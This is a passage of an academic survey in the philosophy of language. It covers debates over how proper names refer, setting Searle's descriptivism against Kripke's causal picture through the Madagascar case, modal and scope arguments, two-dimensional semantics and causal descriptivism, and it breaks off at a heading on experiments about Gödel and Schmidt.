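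These names work because a speaker who understands the system they belong to can tell what each one is for. The street example also shows how such a speaker can go wrong, as Searle's theory predicts. Washington has no J Street, so a visitor who relied only on the alphabet would think he was naming a street when nothing satisfied the content he had in mind.

Kripke has a reasonable answer to all these examples, because he allowed descriptions to introduce names. He can say that the rule for writing numerals, the order of the pharaohs or the alphabet fixes the reference, as a description did for "Neptune". Anyone who later picks up "Ramses VIII" from a book is then on an ordinary chain that begins with the historian who worked out that there must have been such a king. The examples refute the stronger view that a name's bearer must be a cause of the name's use. But even the pharaoh example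 depends on chains, since we refer to Ramses VIII by way of Ramses VII and Ramses IX, whose names came down to us through other people.

Searle's most elaborate example was an imaginary tribe of hunter-gatherers. Everyone knows everyone else, the whole tribe attends the naming of each baby, and children learn the names of people, mountains and lakes when somebody points them out. A strict taboo forbids speaking of the dead, so nobody uses a name for a person they have not met. Searle claimed that the tribe has proper names but no chains of the kind Kripke and Donnellan described. He expected his opponents to object that seeing the bearer is also a causal connection. He answered that this connection is part of what the speaker perceives and remembers, so it is not purely external to the speaker's mind, and that the story could be changed so that descriptions introduce all the tribe's names.

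The example is weaker than it looks, because children in the tribe still learn names from adults. Suppose a father teaching his daughter the name of a lake absent-mindedly points to the wrong one. If the rest of the tribe corrected her, she would probably accept the correction and say that she had been wrong about which lake had that name. If so, she had been trying to use the name as the others did, which is what Kripke's picture requires. A speaker who was present at a baptism needs no chain, and Kripke never said that she did.

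### Madagascar

Searle borrowed his best example of a chain that leads to the wrong place from Evans. "Madagascar", or an earlier form of the word, was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood what the local people called by that name and applied it to the island. The historical details are uncertain, as Noonan notes, but the story only has to be possible. Marco Polo meant to use the name as the local people did, and later speakers meant to use it as he and his readers did, so the chain leads back to the mainland. But the name now refers to the island. In a similar example of Evans's, someone accidentally swaps two babies after their mothers have named them, and everybody later uses "Jack" for a man whom nobody ever baptised with that name.

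Kripke discussed the example briefly in the addenda to his lectures, where he suggested that the social character of naming was important. Noonan reports a fuller answer that Kripke gave in a discussion published in 1974. Speakers may have conflicting intentions without knowing it. They mean to use "Madagascar" as others have used it, and they also mean to talk about a certain island. As talk about the island becomes habitual, the intention to refer to it takes over, and we can no longer legitimately trace the name back past that point. Kripke admitted that this was vague.

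Michael Dummett, an English philosopher and a leading interpreter of Frege, thought the Madagascar example put Kripke in a dilemma. If each speaker only has to intend to preserve the reference, the reference can still change along the chain, as it did with "Madagascar". If the intention also has to succeed, the guarantee that the reference stays the same is trivial. When Y successfully intends to refer to what X refers to, and X refers to *a*, then Y refers to *a*, and the history of the name explains nothing. Noonan concludes that the problem is real and that opponents of descriptivism have no obvious solution. Kripke's defence is that he never claimed to state sufficient conditions. But Noonan also points out that what remains of Kripke's picture is compatible with the view that every speaker connects some identifying description with a name.

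According to Santos, Searle's theory has no difficulty here, because people before and after the mistake connect different contents with the name. But Marco Polo himself had two contents that picked out different places, the land that the local people call "Madagascar" and the island he had in mind. When the student talks about Gödel, her wish to use the name as others do outweighs everything else she believes about him. It is not clear why the same wish would not have made Marco Polo's "Madagascar" refer to the mainland.

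The answer depends on how exactly one words the parasitic content. Searle used two versions that are easy to run together:

- the object to which the person who gave me the name referred
- the object that people in my community call by this name

With the first wording, reference passes unchanged from each speaker to the next, so today's speakers would still refer to the mainland, and Searle would have the same problem as Kripke. The second wording gives the right result for today's speakers, because people in their community use "Madagascar" for the island, whatever Marco Polo's informants meant. It leaves open when the name's reference changed, but perhaps there was no exact moment. The second wording therefore suits Searle much better, even though he took the first from Kripke's account of the chain.

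Searle complained that philosophers regarded any counterexample to descriptivism as a disaster but cheerfully accepted counterexamples to the causal theory as if they did not matter. Kripke has some excuse for this, since he offered a picture rather than a theory and said that it had exceptions. Those who turned the picture into a theory and said that it had replaced descriptions have less excuse.

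### Did the two sides talk past each other?

Cohen thinks that much of the quarrel was a misunderstanding. Kripke and his allies attacked a descriptivism made up of purely general descriptions, which Searle did not hold. Searle attacked a theory of purely external causes, which Cohen says no causal theorist except Devitt ever insisted on. Both sides accepted that names pass from person to person and that intentions play a part in this.

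Kripke's text supports Cohen on this point. Even the version of the causal theory that Evans set up to attack, which Noonan quotes, requires speakers to intend to keep the reference. Devitt would have been a better target for Searle, as he had by then published the article that Cohen mentions and a book that worked out the causal theory in detail. Santos notes that Searle aimed at Kripke and Donnellan. But Santos himself describes causal theorists in general as holding that an external causal relation is enough to name something by pointing. If many people understood the theory that way, Searle's argument about baptisms was worth making, although it did not refute Kripke.

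According to Cohen, the real disagreement is about what speakers conventionally associate with a name and pass on with it. For Frege and Searle it is a sense, or some other way of picking out an object, and for Kripke and Donnellan it is the object itself. This disagreement is important, but it concerns what a name contributes to the sentences in which it occurs. One could agree with Kripke that "Gödel" contributes only Gödel, and also agree with Searle that speakers' intentional content is what attaches the name to him. Cohen recognises that the key question is how names are connected to their bearers, but saying that the connection is direct, with no sense in between, does not explain why "Gödel" is connected to Gödel and not to Schmidt.

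## Necessity and rigidity after Searle

Aristotle might not have taught Alexander, since he could have become a doctor instead. If "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander", this would seem to mean, absurdly, that the teacher of Alexander might not have taught Alexander. Searle answered this modal argument briefly by pointing out that descriptions can be rigid too, and he did not rely much on this answer. Other philosophers have examined such replies much more closely, because anyone who wants descriptive content to give the meaning of a name needs a reply that works. A single description is enough to test these replies, since a cluster of descriptions would behave the same way.

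### Reading the description outside "might"

"The teacher of Alexander might not have taught Alexander" has a true reading as well as an absurd one. Let Tx mean that x taught Alexander, let ◇ mean "it might have been the case that", and let [the x: Tx] mean "exactly one person taught Alexander, and that person is such that". The readings are:

Narrow scope: ◇ [the x: Tx] ¬Tx

Wide scope: [the x: Tx] ◇ ¬Tx

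The narrow reading requires a possible situation in which the one person who taught Alexander did not teach him. The wide reading is that the man who in fact taught Alexander might have done something else, which is true.

Dummett thought this ambiguity could explain what Kripke used rigidity to explain. If names are descriptions that always take wide scope by convention, then "Aristotle might not have taught Alexander" has only the true reading. Chen (2012), in *A Descriptivist Refutation of Kripke's Modal Argument and of Soames's Defence*, quotes Dummett's complaint that Kripke appealed to "different mechanisms to explain comparable phenomena".

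The convention has to be strict, because nobody hears an absurd reading of the sentence about Aristotle. David Sosa, another descriptivist whom Chen quotes, thinks that names sometimes take narrow scope. His example is the remark that without Plato, Aristotle would never have become Aristotle. But people can say the same sort of thing about anyone famous, meaning that the person would not have become the great figure we know. This special use of a name is little evidence of how "Aristotle" works in ordinary sentences.

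A more serious difficulty is that the modal argument does not need a sentence containing "might". Speaks (2007), in *The modal argument and scope distinctions*, states a version about propositions, the things that people assert or believe and that are true or false. Adapted to Alexander's teacher, it runs:

1. If "Aristotle" means "the teacher of Alexander", then "If exactly one person taught Alexander, Aristotle did" expresses the same proposition as "If exactly one person taught Alexander, the teacher of Alexander did".
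2. The proposition about the teacher of Alexander is a necessary truth.
3. Therefore, if "Aristotle" has that meaning, it is a necessary truth that if exactly one person taught Alexander, Aristotle did.

This consequence is false, since someone else could have been Alexander's only teacher. Neither sentence in premise 1 contains "might" or "necessarily", so the convention about scope does not apply to them.

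Chen objects to a similar argument on the grounds that two terms for the same thing cannot always be swapped after "necessarily". He cites Quine's example of the number of planets, which was nine when Quine wrote. Nine is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets is not, since there might have been only five. The example does not help here, because "the number of planets" could have stood for a different number, whereas this argument concerns a single proposition, which cannot both be a necessary truth and not be one.

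A defender of the wide-scope theory could also let the description take scope over the phrase "the proposition that". Caplan argues in *Against widescopism* that if descriptivists let descriptions take scope over "necessarily", they should also let them take scope over "that", and eventually over quotation marks. He thinks they should not go that far, and so should not adopt the wide-scope theory.

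### Belief and necessity together

Scott Soames, an American philosopher of language, attacked the wide-scope theory in an article of 1998 and again in his book *Beyond Rigidity* (2002). One of his arguments, which Chen sets out, combines belief with necessity. With Aristotle as the example, it runs:

1. Necessarily, if Bill believes that Aristotle was a philosopher, and everything Bill believes is true, then Aristotle was a philosopher.
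2. On the wide-scope theory, the last "Aristotle" in premise 1 stands for the man who in fact taught Alexander, whichever possible world we consider.
3. On the same theory, to believe that Aristotle was a philosopher is to believe that the teacher of Alexander was a philosopher.
4. There is a possible world in which Aristotle becomes a doctor, a philosopher named Xenocrates teaches Alexander, and Bill believes that the teacher of Alexander was a philosopher and has no false beliefs.
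5. Therefore, on the wide-scope theory, premise 1 is false.

But premise 1 is a truism. Chen replies that the name has narrow scope in the truism, while Soames gives wide scope to the description that replaces it. Chen argues that a name and its description should have the same scope, and that the truism holds whether that scope is narrow or wide.

Both repairs create problems for the descriptivist. Letting "Aristotle" take narrow scope gives up the convention, and the absurd reading of "Aristotle might not have taught Alexander" comes back. Giving every occurrence wide scope removes the description from Bill's belief, which is then just a belief about a certain man. This undermines the descriptivist's answer to Frege's puzzle. For example, Ava might have believed that Hesperus was shining without believing that Phosphorus was. If both names must be read outside "might", that sentence describes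 an impossible case in which she both has and lacks the same belief about Venus.

Chen argues that some names plainly take narrow scope. "Hamlet might have been a detective" cannot be about someone who exists and might have been a detective, because there is no such person. This is a good reason to doubt that all names take wide scope, but it does not show that "Aristotle" has a second reading. It is also unclear whether fictional names help the descriptivist. Cullison and Caplan (2011), in *Descriptivism, scope, and apparently empty names*, argue that replies based on scope fail for names such as "Sherlock Holmes".

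### "Actual" and "dthat"

Searle's own proposal, to index a description to the actual world, does better, because "The actual teacher of Alexander might not have taught Alexander" is true without any convention about scope. Indexing also answers the version of the modal argument that concerns propositions. "If exactly one person taught Alexander, the actual teacher of Alexander did" is true of our world but false of the world in which Xenocrates taught him, and so is the same sentence with "Aristotle" in place of the description. Soames grants in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* that this repair would save the description theory of meaning if the modal argument were the only objection to it.

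One modal difference may remain between names and actualised descriptions. Kripke said that "Hitler" still refers to Hitler when we suppose that Hitler had never been born, although Kripke later told Kaplan that he was neutral on the question. The actualised description picks out nothing in a world where its bearer does not exist. *In Defence of Obstinacy* argues that if names still refer to their bearers in such worlds, modal considerations alone can show that names are not actualised descriptions.

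Soames's main objection concerns belief. If it had rained once more in Athens last week, people would still have believed that Aristotle was a philosopher. They would not have had any beliefs about our world, in which that rain never fell, and when they used the word "actual" they would have meant their own. The argument has the following steps, where @ is our world:

1. It is possible to believe that Aristotle was a philosopher without believing anything about @.
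2. Necessarily, anyone who believes that the actual teacher of Alexander was a philosopher believes of @ that the one person who taught Alexander in it was a philosopher.
3. Therefore, it is possible to believe that Aristotle was a philosopher without believing that the actual teacher of Alexander was.
4. If "Aristotle" and "the actual teacher of Alexander" had the same content, this would not be possible.
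5. Therefore, they do not have the same content.

Chen calls the argument circular because premise 1 assumes that the name and the description differ in content. But the premise can be supported without any theory of names, as the case of the rain shows. He also argues that the premise is false. Since the name and the actualised description refer to the same man in every possible world, he holds that nobody can believe something about the man under the name without believing it under the description. This is too strong, because "two" and "the smallest prime" stand for the same number in every possible world, but a child who has never heard of primes can believe that two is even without believing that the smallest prime is even. Chen's reply would also commit him to saying that whoever believes that Hesperus is shining believes that Phosphorus is, although he considers it an advantage of descriptivism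 that it distinguishes such beliefs.

A descriptivist could instead deny premise 2 and say that people in the rainy world share our belief because they think of the teacher of Alexander in *their* world in the way we think of him in ours. That would require a theory on which two people can share a belief even though their words are about different worlds. The argument also counts against any other analysis that puts @ into what people believe, and some philosophers find such analyses useful elsewhere.

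Kaplan's operator "dthat", an invented word, avoids the objection in another way. Placed in front of a description, it produces a term whose only contribution to what someone says is the object that fits the description. The difference from "actual" shows even in a simple sentence:

- "The actual teacher of Alexander was a philosopher" attributes something to @, namely that the one person who taught Alexander in it was a philosopher.
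- "Dthat [the teacher of Alexander] was a philosopher" attributes being a philosopher to Aristotle, and nothing about teaching or about @ is part of what the speaker asserts.

"Dthat [the teacher of Alexander] might not have taught Alexander" is therefore true if the man himself might have done something else. People in the rainy world can also share the belief, since they need only have a belief about Aristotle. Soames accepts that "dthat" escapes both objections but sees a serious drawback. "Dthat [the planet people see in the evening]" and "dthat [the planet people see in the morning]" both contribute only Venus, so descriptions no longer explain why it is informative to learn that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Descriptivists had wanted descriptions in the meanings of names chiefly to explain this.

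### Two intensions

Two-dimensional semantics, which the Australian philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson have defended, tries to keep both the object and the descriptive content. An intension, spelled with an "s", is a function from possible worlds to what an expression stands for in them. The two-dimensionalist gives a name two of these functions. Let R(v, w) be whatever "Aristotle" stands for when we describe the world w on the supposition that v is the actual world. Then:

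Primary intension: P(v) = R(v, v)

Secondary intension: S(w) = R(@, w)

Suppose, to keep things simple, that the content connected with "Aristotle" is "the teacher of Alexander". In @ Aristotle taught Alexander, in w₁ Xenocrates did, and in w₂ nobody did. Both men exist in all three worlds. The values of R are:

| World supposed to be actual | Describing @ | Describing w₁ | Describing w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
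| @ | Aristotle | Aristotle | Aristotle |
| w₁ | Xenocrates | Xenocrates | Xenocrates |
| w₂ | nobody | nobody | nobody |

The top row shows the secondary intension, which is the same man throughout, as Kripke requires. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows the primary intension, which is Aristotle, then Xenocrates, then nobody. The ordinary description "the teacher of Alexander" has the same primary intension, but its secondary intension also changes from Aristotle to Xenocrates to nobody.

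On this theory, words such as "might" concern secondary intensions. "Aristotle might not have taught Alexander" is true because Aristotle, whom the name still picks out in w₁, does not teach Alexander there. What a person can know a priori depends on primary intensions. "If exactly one person taught Alexander, Aristotle did" is a priori because it is true all along the diagonal, but contingent because it is false of w₁ in the top row. Kripke said the same of the claim that the stick that defines the metre is one metre long. The theory treats "water" similarly. Its secondary intension picks out H₂O in every world, but its primary intension varies, because the word picks out XYZ if the liquid in the lakes actually turns out to be XYZ.

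"Teacher of Alexander" was only a placeholder, and a defender can choose content that also gives the right answer in Kripke's cases of ignorance and error. Speakers need not be able to state this content. Jackson argued that speakers can tell whom "Aristotle" would refer to, given a detailed enough description of a possible world, so something in their minds must guide them, even if they cannot say what it is. This is close to Searle's view that intentional content need not be in words.

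Soames answers that speakers can refute a proposed description by finding one world where it gives the wrong result, but they may not have an answer for every world. They are likely to disagree about names like "Madagascar", whose users have conflicting intentions. A defender could say that the function has no value in such cases, at least if they are rare. But Soames thinks a name may refer to something even where competent speakers disagree, and then what guides them would not settle its reference.

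His argument against what he calls strong two-dimensionalism again combines belief and necessity. On this version of the theory, "believes" concerns primary intensions while "necessarily" concerns secondary ones. Bill's situation in w₁, where Aristotle is a doctor, brings out the difficulty:

1. In w₁, Bill believes that the teacher of Alexander was a philosopher.
2. "The teacher of Alexander was a philosopher" has the same primary intension as "Aristotle was a philosopher".
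3. If belief reports concern only primary intensions, Bill therefore believes in w₁ that Aristotle was a philosopher.
4. What Bill believes is true in w₁, because Xenocrates was a philosopher.
5. Therefore, Bill has in w₁ a true belief that Aristotle was a philosopher, although Aristotle was not one there.

Michels (2011), in *Soames's argument 1 against strong two-dimensionalism*, replies that the theory allows two ways of stating when a reported belief is true, only one of which leads to the bad result. In Bill's case, step 4 applies the primary intension to w₁. If we apply the secondary intension of "Aristotle was a philosopher" instead, the belief is false in w₁ because Aristotle was a doctor there, so the argument cannot proceed.

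But then the two reports of Bill's belief differ in truth value, even though they were supposed to report one belief. His belief is true if we report him as believing that the teacher of Alexander was a philosopher, but false if we report him as believing that Aristotle was. The two-dimensionalist could say that a report concerns both intensions at once. In that case, people who share only a primary intension no longer share everything we report, and the theory becomes less attractive as an explanation of what people in other worlds have in common with us.

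Soames also objects to how the theory explains necessity. In *Substance and Significance*, he complains that Chalmers and Jackson identify what is really possible with what is conceptually possible. On Kripke's view, it may be necessary that a thing has a certain property if it exists, even though only investigation can show this. Soames traces such necessities to something beyond language, while two-dimensionalists trace them to the two intensions of our words. This dispute is about the nature of possibility, so someone who only wants to know how a name comes to refer to its bearer need not take a side.

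### Leaving only the object in what is said

All these repairs try to make content give the meaning of a name, or at least part of it. If content only fixes the reference, none of them is necessary. Suppose that a speaker's intentional content attaches "Aristotle" to a certain man, a. The name may then contribute just this man to what the speaker says. With T(x, w) meaning that x teaches Alexander in w, "Aristotle might not have taught Alexander" is true if and only if

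∃w ¬T(a, w)

This condition contains no description that could pick out somebody else in another possible world, so the modal argument does not apply to the view. Soames agrees. He argues from speakers' ignorance and error, not from necessity, when he rejects the claim that descriptions fix the reference of most names. Searle can therefore accept everything Kripke said about what might have happened to Aristotle and still hold that intentional content determines whom the name refers to.

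Kripke does not make the further claim in his lectures that a name contributes only its bearer. Salmon (2003), in *Naming, Necessity, and Beyond*, points out that the lectures separate what a name designates from questions about its meaning. Soames added the claim in *Beyond Rigidity*, and his attempts to defend it give a good idea of the difficulties of holding it.

Soames's example is the philosopher Carl Hempel, whom he knew as his neighbour Peter Hempel. If names contribute only their bearers, "Peter Hempel was Carl Hempel" and "Carl Hempel was Carl Hempel" express the same proposition. In *Précis of Beyond Rigidity*, Soames argues that the two sentences seem to differ in meaning because people use them to assert different things. Someone who says that Peter Hempel once taught at Princeton may be asserting to one audience that her neighbour Peter Hempel taught there, and to another that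 the philosopher Peter Hempel did. The sentence itself means only what all such assertions have in common, which is that this man once taught at Princeton.

Braun (2003) doubts that this is enough. Suppose Jill is rational, understands both identity sentences, and thinks that "Carl Hempel was Carl Hempel" is true and "Peter Hempel was Carl Hempel" is false. On Soames's theory, both sentences express the same proposition, and she believes it. It is then hard to see how she could understand the second sentence and still reject it. Braun thinks the best reply is that a person can believe what a sentence expresses without realising that the sentence is true, but he says the book does not explain how.

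In the *Précis*, Soames says he never meant the extra descriptions to explain everything. People can also believe one proposition in different ways, an idea he takes from Salmon, and these ways need not differ in descriptive content. For instance, "My neighbour, Peter Hempel, was the famous philosopher, Carl Hempel" keeps the same content if the two names are exchanged, but someone who did not know that both names belonged to one man might react differently to the two versions. A follower of Searle can welcome this, because the intentional content that fixes a name's reference for Jill may also be her way of thinking about Hempel. That content can explain why she rejects the sentence without being part of what the sentence means.

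Even a very general description is hard to keep in a name's meaning. Braun imagines that Alice gives her pet oysters human-sounding names. Betty, who has never heard of Hempel, hears Alice say of her human neighbour, "Carl Hempel is ill". Betty then says that Carl Hempel is one of Alice's oysters. She has said something false about the neighbour, although she does not take him to be a sentient being. Even if the person who introduces a name must think of its bearer as a human being or an animal, later speakers can apparently use the name without doing so.

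The account also leaves less for meaning to explain. A review of *Beyond Rigidity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that, on Soames's view, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses the same proposition as "Hesperus is Hesperus" and is therefore knowable a priori. Kripke had used the first sentence as a leading example of a necessary truth that nobody could know without astronomy.

In his later work, Soames gives understanding a larger role. People who use "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are expected to know that speakers generally take Hesperus to be visible in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning. A speaker who says that Hesperus is Phosphorus can therefore convey, and even assert, something informative. These assumptions concern when people actually see the planet, so they do not make "Necessarily, Hesperus is Phosphorus" false. The presuppositions Searle described in 1958 allow a quite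 similar answer to Frege's puzzle.

Belief reports remain the hardest case. Ava believes that Hesperus is shining and does not believe that Phosphorus is. If each name contributes only Venus, and the other words mean what they seem to, that statement is literally a contradiction. Soames accepts that "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" and "Ava believes that Phosphorus is shining" must have the same truth value, and tries to explain why they seem not to. Someone who finds this incredible can still hold that content fixes reference, but needs a different theory of what names contribute to belief reports.

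## Ignorance, error and borrowed reference after Searle

Kripke's argument from ignorance and error is the most important objection to the view that a speaker's content fixes a name's reference without having to give its meaning. Devitt, in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, thinks it comes as close to a knock-down argument as anything in philosophy, partly because it needs no far-fetched stories. Many people know Columbus only as the first European to reach America. Raatikainen points out in *Theories of Reference* that this description fits some unknown Viking who got there centuries earlier, yet these people are still talking about Columbus. Searle answered that they also have parasitic content, in that they think of Columbus as the man whom people in their community call "Columbus", and he fits that description.

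Ahumada (2015), in *Language*, defends this answer without reservation. He compares what a speaker believes about the bearer of a name to a dossier. If she discovers that no single thing fits the whole dossier, she has to decide which part of it the name goes with. Someone who believes that Mom knocked over the milk, and then finds out that a visiting cat did it, does not start calling the cat "Mom". Someone who learns that Gödel stole his proof from Schmidt will keep the name for the man others call "Gödel", because it would be foolish to use a famous name differently from everyone else. Ahumada thinks Kripke's examples are convincing only because philosophers tell them without mentioning the speaker's belief about whom others call by the name.

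Searle is right that nearly every adult who uses the name "Columbus" believes that other people use it too. But that belief could fit Columbus without being why the speaker refers to him. Cohen raises this doubt when he says that Searle's reply doesn't show that parasitic content is independent of a causal account of how the name came to belong to its bearer.

### Circularity

Parasitic content, such as "the person called Gödel in my community", includes the relation it should explain, because to call a man "Gödel" is to refer to him by that name. Dayley thinks this description is circular, and suggests that this may be why Frege, Russell and Strawson never used such descriptions.

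Whether the circle does any harm depends on what the other speakers have in mind. Suppose that three people, A, B and C, use the name "Gödel", and let r(A) be the person to whom A refers. If each of them means only the man whom one of the others calls "Gödel", then

r(A) = r(B), r(B) = r(C), r(C) = r(A)

These equations are true if all three refer to Gödel, but they are also true if all three refer to Schmidt or to Napoleon. Now suppose that C was there when Gödel's parents named him, and that she means the baby she saw. The last equation then becomes

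r(C) = the baby C saw

and the other two imply that A and B refer to that baby as well. So parasitic content can fix reference for most speakers if at least one speaker has content of another kind. Searle accepted this, because he held that nobody can introduce a name without some independent way of representing its bearer. Raatikainen explains why parasitic content could not do that job itself. Nobody can launch a ship and name it "Titanic" by thinking of it as the thing to which "Titanic" refers, because the name does not yet refer to anything.

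Soames describes a similar circle between two names. In his example, a speaker knows Cicero only as the Roman orator who denounced Catiline, and Catiline only as the senator whom Cicero denounced. If one name already had a reference, the speaker's description could fix the reference of the other. Otherwise, the speaker knows only that some Roman orator denounced some senator. Searle can break this circle too by appealing to other people who use the names.

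Old names are harder, because the person in C's position may have died long ago. Nobody alive has met the prophet Jonah, and most of what today's scholars believe about him may be legend. If "my community" includes only living speakers, they may all be relying on one another. If it includes the dead, something has to determine which dead speakers count, since the name has been used for many different people. The natural answer is those from whom today's speakers inherited the name.

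This avoids the circle, but only because the content now depends on the chain. Dayley reaches a similar conclusion about Gödel. He imagines a speaker who learned the name from a Mr Smith, who learned it from Gödel's parents, who meant the infant in their arms. Dayley thinks the description works because it really refers to this chain and not to Gödel.

### Causal descriptivism

Some descriptivists welcome that result. According to causal descriptivism, the description that fixes a name's reference mentions the causal chain behind the name. The description might be roughly "whatever stands at the origin of the chain behind this use". David Lewis defended such a view in 1984, Fred Kroon in 1987 and Frank Jackson in 1998. Nozick had already suggested the idea to Kripke. He also suggested it to Devitt at Harvard in 1970, after Devitt, then a graduate student, gave a talk proposing a causal theory.

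Lewis thought that Kripke had refuted only the kind of descriptivism that relies on famous deeds. In a passage Soames quotes, he suggests two descriptions for the place name "Toromeo": "the place I have heard of under the name 'Toromeo'" and "the causal source of this token". He refers readers to the causal theorists for more about the causal relation. Heck reports in *Speaker's Reference, Semantic Reference, and Intuition* that Kroon favoured causal descriptivism partly because he thought it did more justice than the causal theory itself to the way speakers depend on one another.

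To compare the two theories, let u be a particular use of a name and R be whatever relation actually connects such a use to the name's bearer through the chain.

Causal theory: u refers to x because x stands in R to u.

Causal descriptivism is the view that a use u refers to x because x is the only thing that fits the speaker's description "the thing that stands in relation R to this use".

A name always has the same bearer under causal descriptivism as under the causal theory, so a story like the one about Gödel and Schmidt cannot refute the first without also refuting the second.

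Jackson argued that a description of this kind must exist if any theory of reference is true. His argument, which Soames discusses, runs roughly as follows:

1. Facts of some sort determine what a name refers to, so a true theory could state them.
2. Philosophers test theories of reference against what speakers judge about actual and imaginary cases.
3. Something in speakers' minds guides these judgements, even if speakers cannot say what it is.
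4. If a theory agrees with the judgements in every case, a description drawn from it captures what guides the speakers.
5. Therefore, this description fixes the reference of the name.

Soames finds it suspicious that anyone could establish by a priori argument what form an empirical theory must take. He also doubts that anyone could construct a suitable description from speakers' judgements. Such a description could not contain other names or natural kind terms unless something independent fixed their reference, and nobody has shown how to write one without such words.

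Even if there were such a description, step 5 would not follow. People who hear a story about two births can say which woman is the mother of which child, so something in their minds guides them, but it doesn't make either woman a mother. Jackson could answer that what a name refers to, unlike who is whose mother, depends on what speakers do and intend. This is a good reason to think that minds help to fix reference, but they could do so without supplying a description of the whole process.

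Soames objects that Lewis's first description for "Toromeo" is circular, because to hear of a place is to hear somebody refer to it. The second description does not mention reference, but it is too vague. As Raatikainen notes, a friend's question may cause someone to say "Aristotle", and the name does not refer to the question. The description would have to specify R to exclude such causes.

Devitt's first objection is that speakers do not know enough to do this. A speaker must in effect know that the name's bearer stands in R to the name, even if she has never heard of causal descriptivism, and Devitt thinks that not even causal theorists should claim to have discovered exactly what R is. A theory designed to allow for ignorance thus requires speakers to know something that perhaps nobody knows. Jackson can say that their knowledge is implicit and shows in their judgements about cases. That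 defence depends on his argument from those judgements, so the weakness of the argument's last step also weakens the defence.

### Idleness

Devitt's other objection, which he had already made with Kim Sterelny, is that even a speaker who can describe the chain accurately does not need that description to refer. A causal descriptivist accepts that Gödel stands in relation R to the speaker's use of "Gödel". If R is enough to explain why she refers to him, adding a description of R explains nothing further.

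Soames makes a related objection. A description fixes a name's reference only if the speaker refers to the object because it fits the description. A thoughtful speaker might describe Gödel as the referent of the earlier uses from which her own use inherits its reference. In Soames's view, Gödel fits this description only because some other process has already made him the referent, so she would refer to him even if she had never thought of the description.

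Ahumada draws the opposite conclusion, that the chain is superfluous, because he claims its links succeed if and only if the speaker has a suitable description in mind. If the chain and the description always occurred together, this argument would be no worse than Devitt's. To decide whether either is superfluous, one has to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

Suppose two speakers in different communities each think of "the man people here call 'Gödel'". The general condition in their minds is the same, but they refer to different men because the name goes back to a logician in one community and a baker in the other. Reference therefore depends partly on the chain through which a speaker got the name. Now suppose two pupils hear about Napoleon from the same teacher, and one of them decides to give the name to his aardvark. Both got the name through the same chain, but they use it for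 different things because they have different intentions, so reference also depends on what is in the speaker's mind.

Devitt and Soames can accept both results. Soames says that competence with a name involves an intention that determines its referent, and that a speaker can acquire this intention by meaning to use the name as others do. The remaining dispute is whether the intention sets a condition that Gödel satisfies, as Searle thought, or simply makes the speaker's use a continuation of earlier uses.

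Kripke's case of a speaker who wrongly remembers learning "Cicero" from a man who used it for a spy seems to support the second explanation. The speaker's belief about where he got the name leads to the spy, but he still refers to the orator. Searle could reply that the speaker also has a more general thought, about whomever he really got the name from. But since this thought must lead to the same person as the actual history, no example could show that the thought fixes the reference and the history does not.

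Soames adds that causal descriptivists confuse what a name designates with how it came to designate it. It is a convention of a community's language that "Gödel" designates Gödel. How the name was introduced and passed on explains how this convention began and continues, which Soames calls a presemantic matter. Speakers can follow the convention without knowing this history.

This is a strong objection to putting the causal description into the meaning of the name. It is weaker against Searle's claim about what connects names with their bearers, because that claim is presemantic by Soames's own standard. Searle can agree that no rule of English mentions the speaker's community. He still has to show that the content he describes helps explain the connection for every speaker who uses the name.

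### Over-intellectualisation

Devitt thinks that many speakers have no such content when they use a name, and that Searle overlooked this because he misread Kripke. Kripke required a speaker to intend to keep a name's reference only "when he learns it", whereas Searle took him to require this intention at every later use. In Devitt's view, a later speaker needs no such intention. She exercises an ability that she borrowed from someone, even if she does not know who it was or that she borrowed it at all.

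Raatikainen considers this a crucial difference between the two theories. Descriptivism seems to require some description each time a speaker uses a name, whereas the causal theory does not. He suggests that even learning a name may require only a rough understanding of how names work, as long as the learner does not decide to use the name in a new way.

Neither of them thinks that borrowing a name is purely causal. According to Raatikainen, Devitt grants that it is an intentional act, and that the borrower must understand that someone is using the sounds as a name. A worm cannot understand this, so it cannot borrow a reference. Searle was therefore right that the chain runs through people's minds. But someone can understand that "Gödel" is a name without having any thought that singles out its bearer.

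Searle never required speakers to put their content into words or think about it consciously. He could point to a small child who says "Paris" because her mother does and accepts her mother's corrections. She seems to be trying to use the name as her mother uses it. On his theory, however, this willingness to be corrected must belong either to the Network of beliefs and other intentional states or to the Background of capacities. If it belongs to the Network, the child has beliefs about what other people refer to, which seems too much to expect of her. If it belongs to the Background, it cannot set a condition for Paris to satisfy, because the Background represents nothing.

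The Background is the more believable answer, but it makes the child much like the speaker Devitt describes, who simply has a borrowed ability to refer. Searle could insist that she does not yet refer to Paris, but that is hard to accept if she asks when they are going to Paris and her mother answers.

The charge of over-intellectualisation is much less convincing when applied to adults. In an example from Heck, a man who has heard only that Peano discovered certain axioms looks him up on the internet. His search would make no sense unless other people used "Peano" for the man he wanted to know about. He need not put this into words, but he would surely agree if asked. So it is reasonable to say that he has parasitic content, although he might have referred to Peano without it.

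### Davis on content without descriptions

In *Intentionalism, descriptivism, and proper names*, Wayne Davis (2007) suggests a way for Searle to avoid these objections. He begins with Searle's principle that words get their meaning and reference from the intrinsic intentionality of mental states, which he calls Intentionalism. He thinks this principle gives Searle's theory its advantages over both the causal theory and the view that a name means only its bearer. He also thinks the usual arguments against descriptivism refute only the claim that the relevant mental contents are descriptive, so he recommends that philosophers keep Intentionalism and drop descriptivism.

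On such a view, a speaker who knows only that Feynman is a physicist can think of Feynman without thinking of him as "the so-and-so". The thought contains no description that might fit the wrong person, so ignorance and error are no longer a problem. A child can think of Paris without thinking about her mother's use of the name. Learning that Hesperus is Phosphorus could still be informative, since somebody might have two different thoughts of Venus without realising that both are of the same planet.

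The difficulty is to explain what makes the speaker's thought about Feynman rather than Gell-Mann. A descriptivist can answer that Feynman fits the thought's content. Searle, too, required the people who introduce a name to have enough intentional content to identify its bearer. If content need not describe anything, something else has to connect it with Feynman, most obviously the series of people who passed the name on to the speaker. The causal theory would then explain what the thought refers to, instead of what the name refers to. Davis's proposal is a good answer to the claim that Kripke showed mental content to be irrelevant to names, but the principle that words depend on thoughts does not by itself explain how a thought comes to be about one man rather than another.

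### Experiments on Gödel and Schmidt

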